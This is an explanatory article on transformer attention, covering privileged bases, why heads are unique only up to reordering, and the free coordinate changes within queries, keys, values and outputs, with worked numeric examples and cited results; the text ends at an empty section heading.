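# Which bases attention layers privilege: heads, query-key space and value-output space

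## What an attention layer computes, and what makes a basis privileged

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Successive layers update these vectors, and a final step converts them into a prediction of the next token. Attention layers, which carry information from one token position to another, alternate with feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation.

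The heads in a trained attention layer are numbered, and so are the coordinates of its vectors, so we can refer to head 7 or coordinate 12 of a key vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know which of these numbers pick out a real part of the network. Some do, but others are like the grid lines on a map, which could be redrawn at another angle without moving any towns. To tell them apart, we need the layer's formulas and a precise definition of what makes a set of directions special.

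### The residual stream and a single head

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Here x_i is the stream at position i, and d is its dimension. The stream starts as a learned vector for the token at that position. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying x_i by a matrix to get its input, and "writes" to it by adding its output to x_i. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The original 2017 base transformer had d = 512, and in large models d can be in the tens of thousands.

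An attention layer consists of several parallel heads. Each head has three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, that map a vector of length d to one of length d_h, and a fourth, W_O, that maps back from length d_h to length d. The head dimension d_h is small, often 64 or 128. Vectors are columns here, so matrices act on them from the left. One head works as follows.

1. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value: q_i = W_Q x_i, k_i = W_K x_i, v_i = W_V x_i.
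2. For a reading position i and each position j open to it, it computes a score: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_h.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im). For each i the weights are positive and sum to one. The whole table A is the attention pattern.
4. It averages the values with these weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
5. It computes W_O r_i, which the layer adds to x_i.

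In a model that predicts the next token, position i attends only to itself and earlier positions. The model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. The division by √d_h is meant to help training. If the coordinates of q and k were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d_h, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

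These formulas omit bias terms and the normalisation step that rescales x_i before each read. Elhage and colleagues omit them too, on the grounds that neighbouring weights can absorb the biases and everything in the normalisation except the rescaling itself. Many papers write vectors as rows rather than columns, which transposes every matrix and reverses the order of products, so their W_Q W_K^T is W_Q^T W_K here.

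Substituting step 1 into the later steps makes the short vectors disappear:

s_ij = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / √d_h

output at i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, determines where the head attends. The value-output matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what the head writes about a token it attends to. Both are d × d, but their rank is at most d_h because the head's queries, keys and values each have only d_h entries. Running a model with the full matrices would be inefficient. At d = 512 and d_h = 64, the full query-key matrix has 262,144 entries, while its two factors have 65,536 together. The rewriting is useful because it shows that queries, keys and values are intermediate results. For the scores, it holds only when nothing is applied between query and key, and many current models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a rotation there.

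### Heads add up

Vaswani and colleagues describe the end of the layer differently. Their base model has eight heads of dimension 64. It stacks the eight vectors r into one vector of length 512 and multiplies that by a single 512 × 512 output matrix, which looks as if it blends the heads together. Elhage and colleagues show that the matrix only adds. Cut it into vertical blocks, one per head: columns 1 to 64 meet only the result of head 1, columns 65 to 128 only the result of head 2, and so on. With superscripts for heads, and semicolons for stacking vectors on top of one another,

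[W_O^1, W_O^2, …, W_O^H] [r^1; r^2; …; r^H] = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^H r^H

Software usually uses the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The two forms give the same output for every input, so an analyst can treat the layer as H separate heads, each of which has its own output matrix and adds its own vector to the stream.

This alone does not show that heads are the natural parts of the layer, because the same sum can be split into different terms, as 10 is both 6 + 4 and 7 + 3. Whether a different set of heads could do the same work needs a separate argument, which depends on each head having its own softmax.

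### Changing coordinates as a test

A basis of a d-dimensional space is a set of d directions such that every vector is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The numbers a computer stores for a vector are its coordinates in one particular basis. Multiplying these coordinates by an invertible matrix M gives new ones and loses no information, because multiplying by M^-1 recovers the originals. Rotations are invertible matrices that also preserve lengths and angles.

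Elhage and colleagues call a basis privileged when something in a model's architecture encourages features (the properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with the basis directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a more precise version for word embeddings, the vectors a language model starts with. Multiplying the embeddings by a random invertible matrix M, and applying M^-1 in the weights that come next, gives an identical model with completely different coordinates, so the original basis was not privileged.

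The same move works as a test on any internal vector z. An invertible matrix M is a free transform if we can change the weights that produce z so that they produce Mz instead, then change the weights that use z so that the network still gives the same output for every possible input, not just a sample. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, uses the physics term "gauge" for this kind of freedom, as do several later papers. If every invertible M is free, the architecture privileges no basis of that space. If only some are free, it privileges whatever those transforms leave unchanged. A canonical unit is a part of the model that stays the same under every free transform, apart from relabelling.

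A linear bottleneck, y = BAx, passes the test for every invertible M, because replacing A with MA and B with BM^-1 leaves the product BA unchanged. A hidden layer with ReLU, the activation function that sets negative coordinates to zero, fails the test for a rotation, because ReLU then removes a different part of the vector and no later matrix can compensate.

Two vectors show the failure. ReLU sends both (1, −1) and (1, −2) to (1, 0), so the next matrix gives them the same output. If both vectors are first rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise, ReLU produces roughly (1.41, 0) and (2.12, 0), and the next matrix would still have to send these to the same output. But the second is 1.5 times the first, so a matrix can do this only if that output is zero.

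*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies, for a range of activation functions, which invertible matrices can be applied before the function and undone by another matrix after it. With no activation function, every invertible matrix can. With ReLU, only reorderings of the coordinates combined with positive rescalings can, and these map each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis. With GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, only the reorderings can, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes. Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer just before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with rescaling, so retraining did not compensate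 for the rotations in practice. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether features line up with the axes of a ReLU layer, but it does not guarantee that they do, and *Toy Models of Superposition* contains many cases where they do not.

The residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's function, but the compensation must extend well beyond the next matrix. *ARO* (2026) shows that it takes one shared rotation R in the embeddings, every layer and the output head. A matrix that reads from the stream, such as W_Q, becomes W_Q R^T, and a matrix that writes to it, such as W_O, becomes R W_O. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation numerically, to about 10^-14, and finds that the same rotation without compensation changes the function. Normalisation limits this freedom to rotations. The common variant RMSNorm divides a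 vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves but a general invertible matrix does not. Many models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned gain, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) says these gains help privilege a basis. That seems right for the weights as stored, but the next matrix can absorb the gains, after which the stream can be rotated as before.

Elhage and colleagues list tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as the only vectors in a transformer with a privileged basis. Queries, keys, values, head outputs and the residual stream have none. Their models did not use rotary embeddings, so the classification of queries and keys needs to be rechecked for models that do.

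### Facts about the model and facts about its weights

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) turn the test into a general criterion in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible change of the weights preserves the network's function but alters a quantity computed from its internals, that quantity describes the parameterisation, meaning the particular weights used to express the function, and not the model. The architecture sets the minimum invariance required, and an analyst can require more.

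Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, applied this criterion to a common method of ranking attention heads by the size of their we weights' gradients. Multiplying a head's W_Q by a number c and its W_K by 1/c leaves the attention scores and the model's predictions unchanged, but divides the query gradients by c and multiplies the key gradients by c. Across 66 audits of text classifiers, the median overlap between the three top-ranked heads before and after such rescalings was one in three. In the largest of 14 pruning audits, the method was used to prune two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions. The heads selected for removal differed in only four of 22 heads, but one pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, about the same as guessing between two answers.

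Kim chose those rescalings deliberately, and the 44-point gap is not typical of an untouched model. In the study's eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance paired matrices. Still, rankings changed under even the mildest rescalings that Kim tried. Ranking heads by removing each one and measuring the effect on the output gave the same decisions in both versions, as the criterion predicts for a measurement of the function itself.

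One objection is that training produces one specific set of weights, and the geometry of that set is a fact about it even if many equivalent sets exist. Yao and colleagues raise this objection and accept it. They answer that such a fact concerns the weights together with the procedure that produced them, so anyone who claims more has to show that it holds across random seeds and training runs. That seems fair, and it still allows a weaker kind of privilege.

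A basis is privileged by architecture when no free transform can move it. It is privileged by training when free transforms can move it, but training tends to produce weights in which it stands out anyway. The residual stream is an example of the second kind. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. Yet randomly rotating a whole trained model, with normalisation adjusted to allow it, barely changed its loss. They tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and therefore depends on the coordinates. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*,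 supports this explanation. It tested the effect of the optimiser directly, though on a very small model, and found no such basis when the 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain gradient descent (SGD).

Applying the test to attention leaves three questions. Can we mix heads with each other, as we can mix the coordinates of a linear bottleneck? Can we mix the coordinates inside a single head? Which of these mixtures does rotary position embedding (RoPE) rule out, given that it rotates pairs of query and key coordinates through angles proportional to token position?

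## Why heads cannot be mixed: each has its own softmax

A layer with eight heads of dimension 64 computes 512 value coordinates at every token. The layer applies softmax to each head separately, which prevents mixing these coordinates across heads. In an ordinary linear bottleneck, any invertible 512 × 512 matrix could mix them, and the division into eight blocks of 64 would be arbitrary.

### What the softmax acts on

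Each of a head's attention weights at a reading position depends only on the full list of that head's scores there, one per token, and not on the scores of other heads. The individual coordinates of queries and keys affect the weights only through their dot products.

ReLU fixes the axes of a hidden vector, while the softmax fixes the token positions, which index the entries in each list of attention scores, and the head each list belongs to. The softmax singles out no direction inside a head, so the choice of coordinates there remains free. But each head averages its values with its own softmax weights, so a matrix that mixes the values of two heads beforehand combines numbers that the layer would average with different weights.

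### Mixing two heads, with numbers

In an example with two tokens and two heads of dimension 1, each value is a single number. At some reading position, head 1 has the attention pattern (1, 0) and head 2 has (0, 1). Head 1's values at the two tokens are (2, 0) and head 2's are (0, 4), so head 1 outputs 2 and head 2 outputs 4.

Now suppose we mix the heads by rotating their values. The two heads' values form the pair (2, 0) at token 1 and the pair (0, 4) at token 2. Rotating both pairs 45 degrees clockwise gives roughly (1.41, −1.41) and (2.83, 2.83). Head 1 still attends to token 1 and outputs 1.41, while head 2 still attends to token 2 and outputs 2.83. Rotating (1.41, 2.83) back by 45 degrees gives −1 and 3 instead of the original outputs, 2 and 4.

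For a clockwise rotation through any angle, with cosine c and sine s, the error in head 1's result is

Σ_j (A^1_ij − A^2_ij) (c s v^2_j − s² v^1_j)

where superscripts number the heads. The error in head 2 has the same first factor. If the two patterns agree, every term vanishes and the mixing is harmless.

The same holds for H heads and any invertible mixing matrix M with entries m_ab. Applying M^-1 after the averaging restores every result for all values exactly when m_ab (A^a_ij − A^b_ij) = 0 for all heads a and b and all positions. So M can combine two heads only if their attention patterns are identical. No other matrix N can replace M^-1. N would have to restore the weights on each token separately, and since each head's weights sum to one, summing these requirements over the tokens gives NM = I, so N must be M^-1.

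Mixing queries and keys fails at an earlier step, when the heads compute their scores. Suppose that the two heads' queries at the reading position are (3, 1), and that their keys are (1, 1) at token 1 and (1, −1) at token 2. Head 1's scores for the two tokens are 3 and 3, and head 2's are 1 and −1. Rotating the query pair and both key pairs 45 degrees clockwise preserves their dot products, so the sum of the two heads' scores stays at 4 for token 1 and 2 for token 2. But head 1's scores become 4 and 0, and head 2's become 0 and 2. After the softmax, head 1's attention pattern changes from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.98, 0.02), and head 2's from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.88). A single head with both coordinates would be unaffected, because its softmax would take only the sums as input.

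*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts how much freedom the query and key weights lose when attention is split into separate heads. With a stream of dimension 512, one head of dimension 512 has 512² = 262,144 independent directions in which its query and key weights can move without changing their product. Eight heads of dimension 64 have 8 × 64² = 32,768 in total. Both layers have 524,288 query and key weights, so the share of directions that affect the scores rises from 1/2 to 15/16.

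### Only the order of the heads is free

These examples rule out mixing. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that, under mild conditions, an entirely different set of heads cannot produce the same output for every input either. Their first theorem concerns a layer whose heads all have different query-key matrices. If the layer outputs zero for every sequence of every length, then every head's value-output matrix is zero. Heads with different query-key matrices therefore cannot cancel one another.

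Uniqueness follows by subtracting one layer from the other. If two layers give the same output on every input, we can combine their heads into one large layer, negating the value-output matrices of the second set, and this layer always outputs zero. When a head from the first layer has the same query-key matrix as a head from the second, we merge the two by adding their value-output matrices. By the theorem, every value-output matrix in the resulting layer is zero. So any unmerged head had a zero value-output matrix to begin with, and any two merged heads had equal value-output matrices before the negation. Apart from heads that always output zero, the two layers therefore contain the same heads, possibly in a different order.

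To get from these products back to the weights, the second theorem assumes that the query-key matrices within each layer are pairwise distinct, that the head dimensions do not exceed d, and that the query-key and value-output matrices have the maximum rank the head dimension allows. Two layers then compute the same function exactly when reordering the heads and applying an invertible change of coordinates inside each head turns one set of weights into the other. Tran and colleagues interpret the independence result as showing that each head plays its own unique role. This is true algebraically, but the result does not establish whether a head does one recognisable job.

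Rotary embeddings need a stronger theorem because they make the matrix between query and key depend on the distance between the two tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the heads are again linearly independent if no head has a zero score matrix at any distance and any two heads differ at one or more distances, even if they agree at others. If the full-rank condition also holds, two layers that compute the same function have the same number of heads, and reordering is again the only freedom between heads.

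The idea of the 2026 proof is visible with two heads and no rotation. Each head's output is a fraction whose denominator is its own softmax sum. Multiplying by both denominators turns the claim that the layer outputs zero into

Σ_p Σ_q exp(x_i^T W_QK^1 x_p + x_i^T W_QK^2 x_q) (W_OV^1 x_p + W_OV^2 x_q) = 0

with one term for each way of letting head 1 pick a token p and head 2 pick a token q. (The factor 1/√d_h is absorbed into W_QK.) This is an exponential polynomial, a sum of exponentials of polynomials with polynomial coefficients. Terms with different exponents cannot cancel for all inputs, any more than e^t and e^2t can, so the total coefficient of each exponent must be zero. Take p and q to be different tokens. Swapping them gives the same exponent only if the two query-key matrices are equal. If they differ, the term stands alone, and W_OV^1 x_p + W_OV^2 x_q must be zero for all x_p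 and x_q, which forces both value-output matrices to be zero. If they are equal, the two terms combine, and the equation forces only the sum W_OV^1 + W_OV^2 to be zero. The general proof needs much more combinatorics, because heads that agree at some distances produce many coinciding exponents.

The output has to be required to vanish for sequences of every length, because three different heads can cancel on two-token sequences without cancelling on longer ones. This happens when their query-key matrices are W, −W and 0, and their value-output matrices are B, B and −2B. With two tokens, if the first head puts weight 0.88 on token 1, the second puts 0.12 there and the third puts 0.50, so the sum is 0.88 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.50 = 0. The weights on token 2 cancel in the same way. With a third token, the sum need not be zero. If W gives scores of 2, 0 and 0, the three heads' weights on token 1 are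 0.79, 0.06 and 0.33, and the same sum is about 0.18.

Three tokens are enough. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) uses inputs in which two tokens are identical and the third differs from them by t times a chosen direction. A head's weight on the odd token is then e^(at) / (e^(at) + 2), where a depends on the head's query-key matrix. As t varies, heads with different values of a trace linearly independent curves. The argument uses only one number, read at the final token, which is useful for language models because only the final token attends to the whole sequence. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) adapts a similar three-token argument to layers whose full output is visible. An earlier result, in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), relied on the much stronger assumption that the heads occupy mutually orthogonal subspaces, so that a suitable input silences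 all heads but one.

Tran and colleagues (2026) note that the conditions of these theorems hold almost surely, meaning that randomly drawn weights violate them with probability zero. Exact ties between trained heads are also unlikely, but near-ties may not be, and the theorems do not cover them. The theorems also treat a layer as a function of arbitrary vectors, whereas a layer inside a trained network receives only vectors that earlier layers can produce.

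Less is settled about whole models. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, report a proof that equivalent layers have the same attention weights up to a reordering of heads, and they extend the result to complete models as a product of the layers' separate freedoms. That product omits the shared rotation of the residual stream, so it cannot be a full list for every architecture. The omission does not affect heads, because the shared rotation leaves every attention pattern unchanged. Tran and colleagues write that they know of no complete account across the layers of a deep model. In experiments on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Wang and Wang found that transforms within their list preserved outputs to machine precision, while transforms outside it caused large errors. These results support the theory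 but do not prove that the list is complete.

Because heads can be reordered freely, head 3 of one model need not correspond to head 3 of another, which matters when comparing the two. Tran and colleagues re-initialised and retrained the first attention layer of six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer. They then measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the weights of two such models. Their method pairs heads by the distance between their query-key matrices and between their value-output matrices, then aligns the coordinates inside each pair. Of the 24 possible pairings, the one it chose ranked between 2.2 and 4.7 on average. When heads were paired but not aligned internally, roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the rise in loss remained.

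Uniqueness also concerns the layer's behaviour over many inputs, and a single output vector carries less information. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that once a layer has summed its heads, no later linear map can recover one head's share from the sum alone. This seems too strong as a general claim. In the 2017 base design, the stacked output matrix is 512 × 512. If it is invertible, each head writes into its own 64-dimensional subspace, and a suitable matrix can separate the shares. The paper acknowledges that the joint map may be invertible, and bases its argument on the need to know the head coordinates before assigning a component to a head. The claim that no linear map can recover a head's share does hold where the heads' output subspaces overlap.

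### Heads that can trade

Two heads with the same query-key matrix always have the same pattern, so the layer depends only on the sum of their value-output matrices. One head can take over a piece of the other's work: adding a matrix C to W_OV^1 and subtracting it from W_OV^2 changes nothing, provided that both results still fit within rank d_h. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* handles this case by merging such heads into one before stating its uniqueness result. The merged head is then the canonical unit, and the division of its value content between two numbered heads is arbitrary. (Designs that share keys and values between heads are a separate case, because their queries still differ.)

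Two heads can also have nearly the same attention pattern on some inputs even when their query-key matrices are quite different. Suppose both heads in the earlier example attend mostly to the first token, with patterns (0.98, 0.02) and (0.96, 0.04), and their values are unchanged. Their outputs are 1.96 and 0.16. Mixing the values by 45 degrees, attending and rotating back gives 1.90 and 0.14. The errors are 0.06 and 0.02, compared with 3 and 1 in the earlier example, because every term in the error is multiplied by the difference between the patterns.

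Two heads are nearly exchangeable on inputs where their attention patterns almost match, but mixing them is not a free transform, because it would change the layer's output on inputs where the patterns differ. If a researcher studies the heads only on text where both attend mostly to the first token, the layer's behaviour barely constrains which head supplies which part of the output. Determining that requires inputs on which the patterns differ.

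### Attention without the softmax

If the softmax is what makes heads unique, removing it should loosen the division. Unnormalised linear attention does exactly this, using the raw scores as weights:

output at i = Σ_j (x_i^T W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j

The output is now linear in W_QK, so any way of writing W_QK as a sum splits the head into several heads that share its value-output matrix. One such sum is always available. If w_c and u_c are the c-th rows of W_Q and W_K, written as columns, then

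W_QK = w_1 u_1^T + w_2 u_2^T + … + w_{d_h} u_{d_h}^T

A head of dimension 64 is therefore exactly equal to 64 heads whose query-key matrices have rank one. Changing the coordinates inside the head before splitting it gives a different set of 64, so there are infinitely many such splits.

In the earlier example, a two-dimensional head with query (3, 1) and keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) scores the tokens 4 and 2. Its two coordinates, taken as separate heads, score them (3, 3) and (1, −1), which add up to (4, 2), so the split is exact without a softmax. After a softmax, the original head has weights (0.88, 0.12), while the two pieces have (0.50, 0.50) and (0.88, 0.12). The pieces' weights add up to (1.38, 0.62), and even halving that to (0.69, 0.31) does not give the original head's weights.

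*Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) works out the single-head case for inputs of at least two tokens. Without normalisation, the function determines the query-key and value matrices up to one rescaling, since multiplying the first by λ and the second by 1/λ leaves the function unchanged. There are two exceptions. If the function is zero, one of the matrices must be zero but the other can be anything. If both matrices have rank one, a token x_j contributes (q · x_i)(k · x_j)(v · x_j) h for some vectors q, k, v and h, and swapping the key direction k with the value direction v leaves this product unchanged. With normalisation, a nonzero function determines both matrices exactly.

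Henry and colleagues' uniqueness result does not contradict the splitting, since it compares one head with one other head and they leave layers with several heads to future work. If the number and dimension of the heads are fixed, the limits on rank might still determine the heads in typical cases, even without a softmax. The independence theorems for softmax attention hold for query-key and value-output matrices of any rank, so several different heads could not together reproduce a single head even if head dimensions were unlimited.

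### Mixing heads on purpose

Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020) built mixing between heads into the architecture in *Talking-Heads Attention*. Their layer adds one learned matrix that combines the scores of different heads just before the softmax, and another that combines the resulting weights just after it. Each softmax still normalizes a single list of scores over token positions. The layer therefore has three separate head counts: the number of query-key heads that produce raw scores, the number of softmaxes, and the number of value heads.

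Ordinary attention cannot absorb these matrices into its existing weights at the same head dimension. If P has entries P_ah and combines the scores, then softmax h receives scores from the query-key matrix

Σ_a P_ah W_QK^a

whose rank can be as large as that of all the query-key heads together. A weighted sum of value-output matrices plays the same role on the other side. The independence theorem applies to these combined matrices, since it sets no limit on rank. The units that stay distinct up to reordering are therefore the softmaxes, each with its combined query-key and value-output matrices, while a single query-key head no longer belongs to any particular value head.

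The main test used T5, a text model trained to fill in missing spans. The models had a stream of dimension 768. The head dimension shrank as the number of heads grew, which kept the parameter count almost constant. The table gives log-perplexity (lower is better) after full training.

| Heads | Ordinary attention | Talking-heads attention |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.695 | 1.659 |
| 12 | 1.678 | 1.641 |
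| 24 | 1.669 | 1.624 |
| 48 | 1.682 | 1.603 |

Ordinary attention gets worse when the number of heads rises from 24 to 48. Shazeer and colleagues attribute this to keys of length 16 being too short to match tokens well. Talking-heads attention keeps improving, since every softmax can use all the queries and keys. At 24 heads, the two matrices add only 1,152 parameters per attention layer, but each training step takes 0.22 seconds instead of 0.17. Each full-length figure comes from one run, but four shorter runs per setting varied by much less than the gaps between the two designs.

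In a 12-layer BERT model with 12 heads, the trained matrices still mixed the heads, and the entries linking a head to itself were not markedly larger than those linking it to other heads. Another experiment independently varied the numbers of query-key heads, softmaxes and value heads. With six of each, the log-perplexity was 1.659. Raising only the number of softmaxes to 24 lowered it to 1.641. Keeping six softmaxes but raising the query-key and value heads to 24, with correspondingly shorter vectors, gave 1.667.

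## Inside a head, the coordinates are free: queries, keys, values and outputs

The softmax keeps heads separate, but within a head it depends on the queries and keys only through their dot products. Any invertible d_h × d_h matrix can transform the queries without changing these dot products, provided the keys are transformed to compensate. Any such matrix can also transform the values if the output matrix compensates. Rotary position embeddings remove most of this freedom for queries and keys but none of it for values. The formulas below assume a model without rotary embeddings.

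### Two free transforms

Suppose we replace W_Q with M W_Q, where M is invertible, so that every query q_i becomes M q_i. To compensate, we replace W_K with M^-T W_K, where M^-T is the inverse of the transpose of M. The scores stay the same:

(M q_i) · (M^-T k_j) = q_i^T M^T M^-T k_j = q_i · k_j

So does the query-key matrix:

(M W_Q)^T (M^-T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^-T W_K = W_QK

Stretching the queries in some direction therefore means shrinking the keys in that direction. If M doubles every query, M^-T halves every key. If M is a rotation, M^-T equals M, so queries and keys undergo the same rotation.

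For the values, we replace W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^-1. Between these two matrices the head takes a weighted average, and N passes straight through it:

Σ_j A_ij (N v_j) = N Σ_j A_ij v_j = N r_i

The new output matrix, W_O N^-1, then cancels N, since W_O N^-1 N r_i = W_O r_i, and W_OV is unchanged. The cancellation works because the average applies the same weight A_ij to every coordinate of v_j, whereas a ReLU at this point would prevent it.

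We can choose M and N freely and independently, because M leaves the attention pattern unchanged and N does not affect the scores. We can also choose them separately for every head in every layer. Coordinate 12 of a head's keys therefore has no connection with coordinate 12 of its values or of another head's keys. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both transforms, and Wang and Wang report a proof that no free transform of a standard layer ties the query-key side to the value-output side.

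The one restriction is that a head must use the same M and the same N at every token position, because it applies the same weights everywhere. Bento and Seabra (2026) note in *GaugeQuant* that this makes the word "gauge" slightly loose, since a gauge transformation in physics can vary from point to point.

### The same score, split three ways

In a head of dimension 2 with the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1), the score before the division by √d_h is 3 + 2 = 5. Coordinate 1 supplies three fifths of that score in this basis, but its share can change under a change of basis that leaves the score the same.

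Now let M be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds a vector's second coordinate to its first. M^-T subtracts the first coordinate from the second. The query becomes (3, 2), the key becomes (3, −2), and the score is 9 − 4 = 5. Coordinate 2 now lowers the score, whereas before it raised it. If M instead has rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1), the query becomes (1, 0), the key becomes (5, 1), and the score is 5 + 0 = 5, all of which comes from coordinate 1.

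For a single query and key with a nonzero score, we can choose M to produce any split we like. The same M applies to all of a head's queries and keys, so we cannot choose the splits for different pairs independently. But the layer computes the same function whichever M we choose, so that function gives no reason to treat one split as the right one.

Angles change too. Under the first M, the cosine between the query and the key falls from 0.71 to 0.38, while their dot product stays at 5. The orthogonal keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, −1) and (0, 1), whose cosine is about −0.71.

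The values behave the same way. Suppose two tokens have values (2, 0) and (0, 4) and the head attends to them with weights 0.75 and 0.25, which gives r = (1.5, 1). If N also adds the second coordinate to the first, the values become (2, 0) and (4, 4), and their weighted average is (2.5, 1). Multiplying by N^-1 returns (1.5, 1). Originally, coordinate 1 is zero for the second token, so it looks like a detector for the first, but after the transform it is larger for the second token.

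### Biases, and where zero lies

Many models add a bias vector to each of these quantities, so that q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, and likewise for keys and values. Each bias must be transformed in the same way as its matrix: b_Q becomes M b_Q, b_K becomes M^-T b_K, and b_V becomes N b_V. The output bias b_O, which the layer adds after W_O, does not change. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) gives the same rule for queries and keys, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* shows that transforming the matrices without the biases changes the scores.

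Biases also bring a new freedom. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

q_i · k_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms do not depend on j, so they add the same amount to every score at a reading position. This shift does not change the softmax output, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Since b_K occurs only in those two terms, the key bias has no effect on the layer's output. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* confirms this in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, where the key-bias gradients were numerically zero and the query-bias gradients were small but not zero.

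The value bias does affect the head's output, but the output bias can replace it. A head's attention weights sum to one, so b_V adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to the head's output whatever the attention pattern. The residual stream receives only the sum of b_O and these constant vectors from all heads. In a layer with d = 768 whose heads together have 768 coordinates, a model could therefore drop all 1,536 key and value bias parameters, with b_O absorbing the value biases' contribution.

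So in a model with biases, even the zero point of the keys and values is arbitrary. If we add (1, 1) to every key, the orthogonal keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. The same two keys can have a cosine of 0, −0.71 or 0.8 in models with identical outputs. The zero point of the queries is not arbitrary, because adding a vector c to every query adds c · k_j to each score, an amount that varies from token to token.

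The arbitrary zero point matters for a common experiment, in which a researcher removes a head by setting its output to zero. Moving a constant from b_V into b_O leaves the intact model unchanged, but it changes how much the experiment removes. Replacing the head's output with its average over many inputs avoids the problem, because the constant then stays in the model either way. (Kim's head-removal test avoided it too, because rescaling leaves this constant where it is.)

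### What survives

The table sorts the contents of a head by whether they survive every choice of M and N.

| Part of the head | Survives | Depends on the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights | W_QK and its rank; the subspaces of the stream that W_Q and W_K read | Entries, rows and norms of W_Q and W_K |
| Value and output weights | W_OV and its rank; the subspace that W_V reads and the one that W_O writes to | Entries and norms of W_V and W_O; rows of W_V; columns of W_O |
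| Queries and keys | Scores; linear relations, such as one key being the sum of two others | Coordinates, lengths, angles, principal components |
| Values | What each value becomes after W_O; linear relations | Coordinates, lengths, angles, principal components |
| The head as a whole | Attention pattern; output | |

If the model has biases and we also allow shifts of the zero point, the scores at each query position change only by a constant, and a head's output changes only by a constant vector. These shifts preserve linear relations only between differences of keys or between differences of values.

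The subspaces stay the same because M only recombines the rows of W_Q. A direction in the stream has no effect on a head's queries if every row of W_Q is orthogonal to it, and recombining the rows cannot change which directions are orthogonal to all of them. Similarly, N^-1 recombines the columns of W_O, which doesn't change the set of vectors the head can write.

Replacing the ordinary dot product between keys with another fixed inner product cannot make lengths and angles independent of the coordinates, by Corollary 4.2 of Yao and colleagues. Let b(k, k′) be any fixed bilinear measure of two keys, and let M multiply every query by 1/c, so that every key is multiplied by c. Then b(ck, ck′) = c² b(k, k′). If the transform leaves the measure unchanged, this must equal b(k, k′) for every positive c, so b is zero everywhere. The same argument works for queries, and for values with N in place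 of M. The attention score is unaffected because it pairs a query with a key, and their changes cancel.

Lengths and angles do have usable substitutes in the residual stream, which M and N do not touch. We can write a score without biases as

s_ij = (W_K^T q_i) · x_j / √d_h

The vector W_K^T q_i has d components and gives the direction in the stream that the query matches. M cancels out of it, so an analyst can use these vectors to compare two queries from the same head or from different heads. The counterpart for values is W_O v_j, the vector that the head would write if it attended only to token j. A shared rotation of the stream is still possible, but it preserves lengths and angles.

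Comparisons between heads need this kind of care because each head has its own M. Yao and colleagues discuss a 2026 paper in which Fokoué multiplies the key matrices of two heads and relates the singular values of the product (the factors by which it stretches space) to the angles between the heads' subspaces. Transforming each head by its own M changes those singular values but not the subspaces, so the method works if the analyst first replaces each key matrix with an orthonormal basis of the subspace it reads.

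### Methods that measure the coordinates

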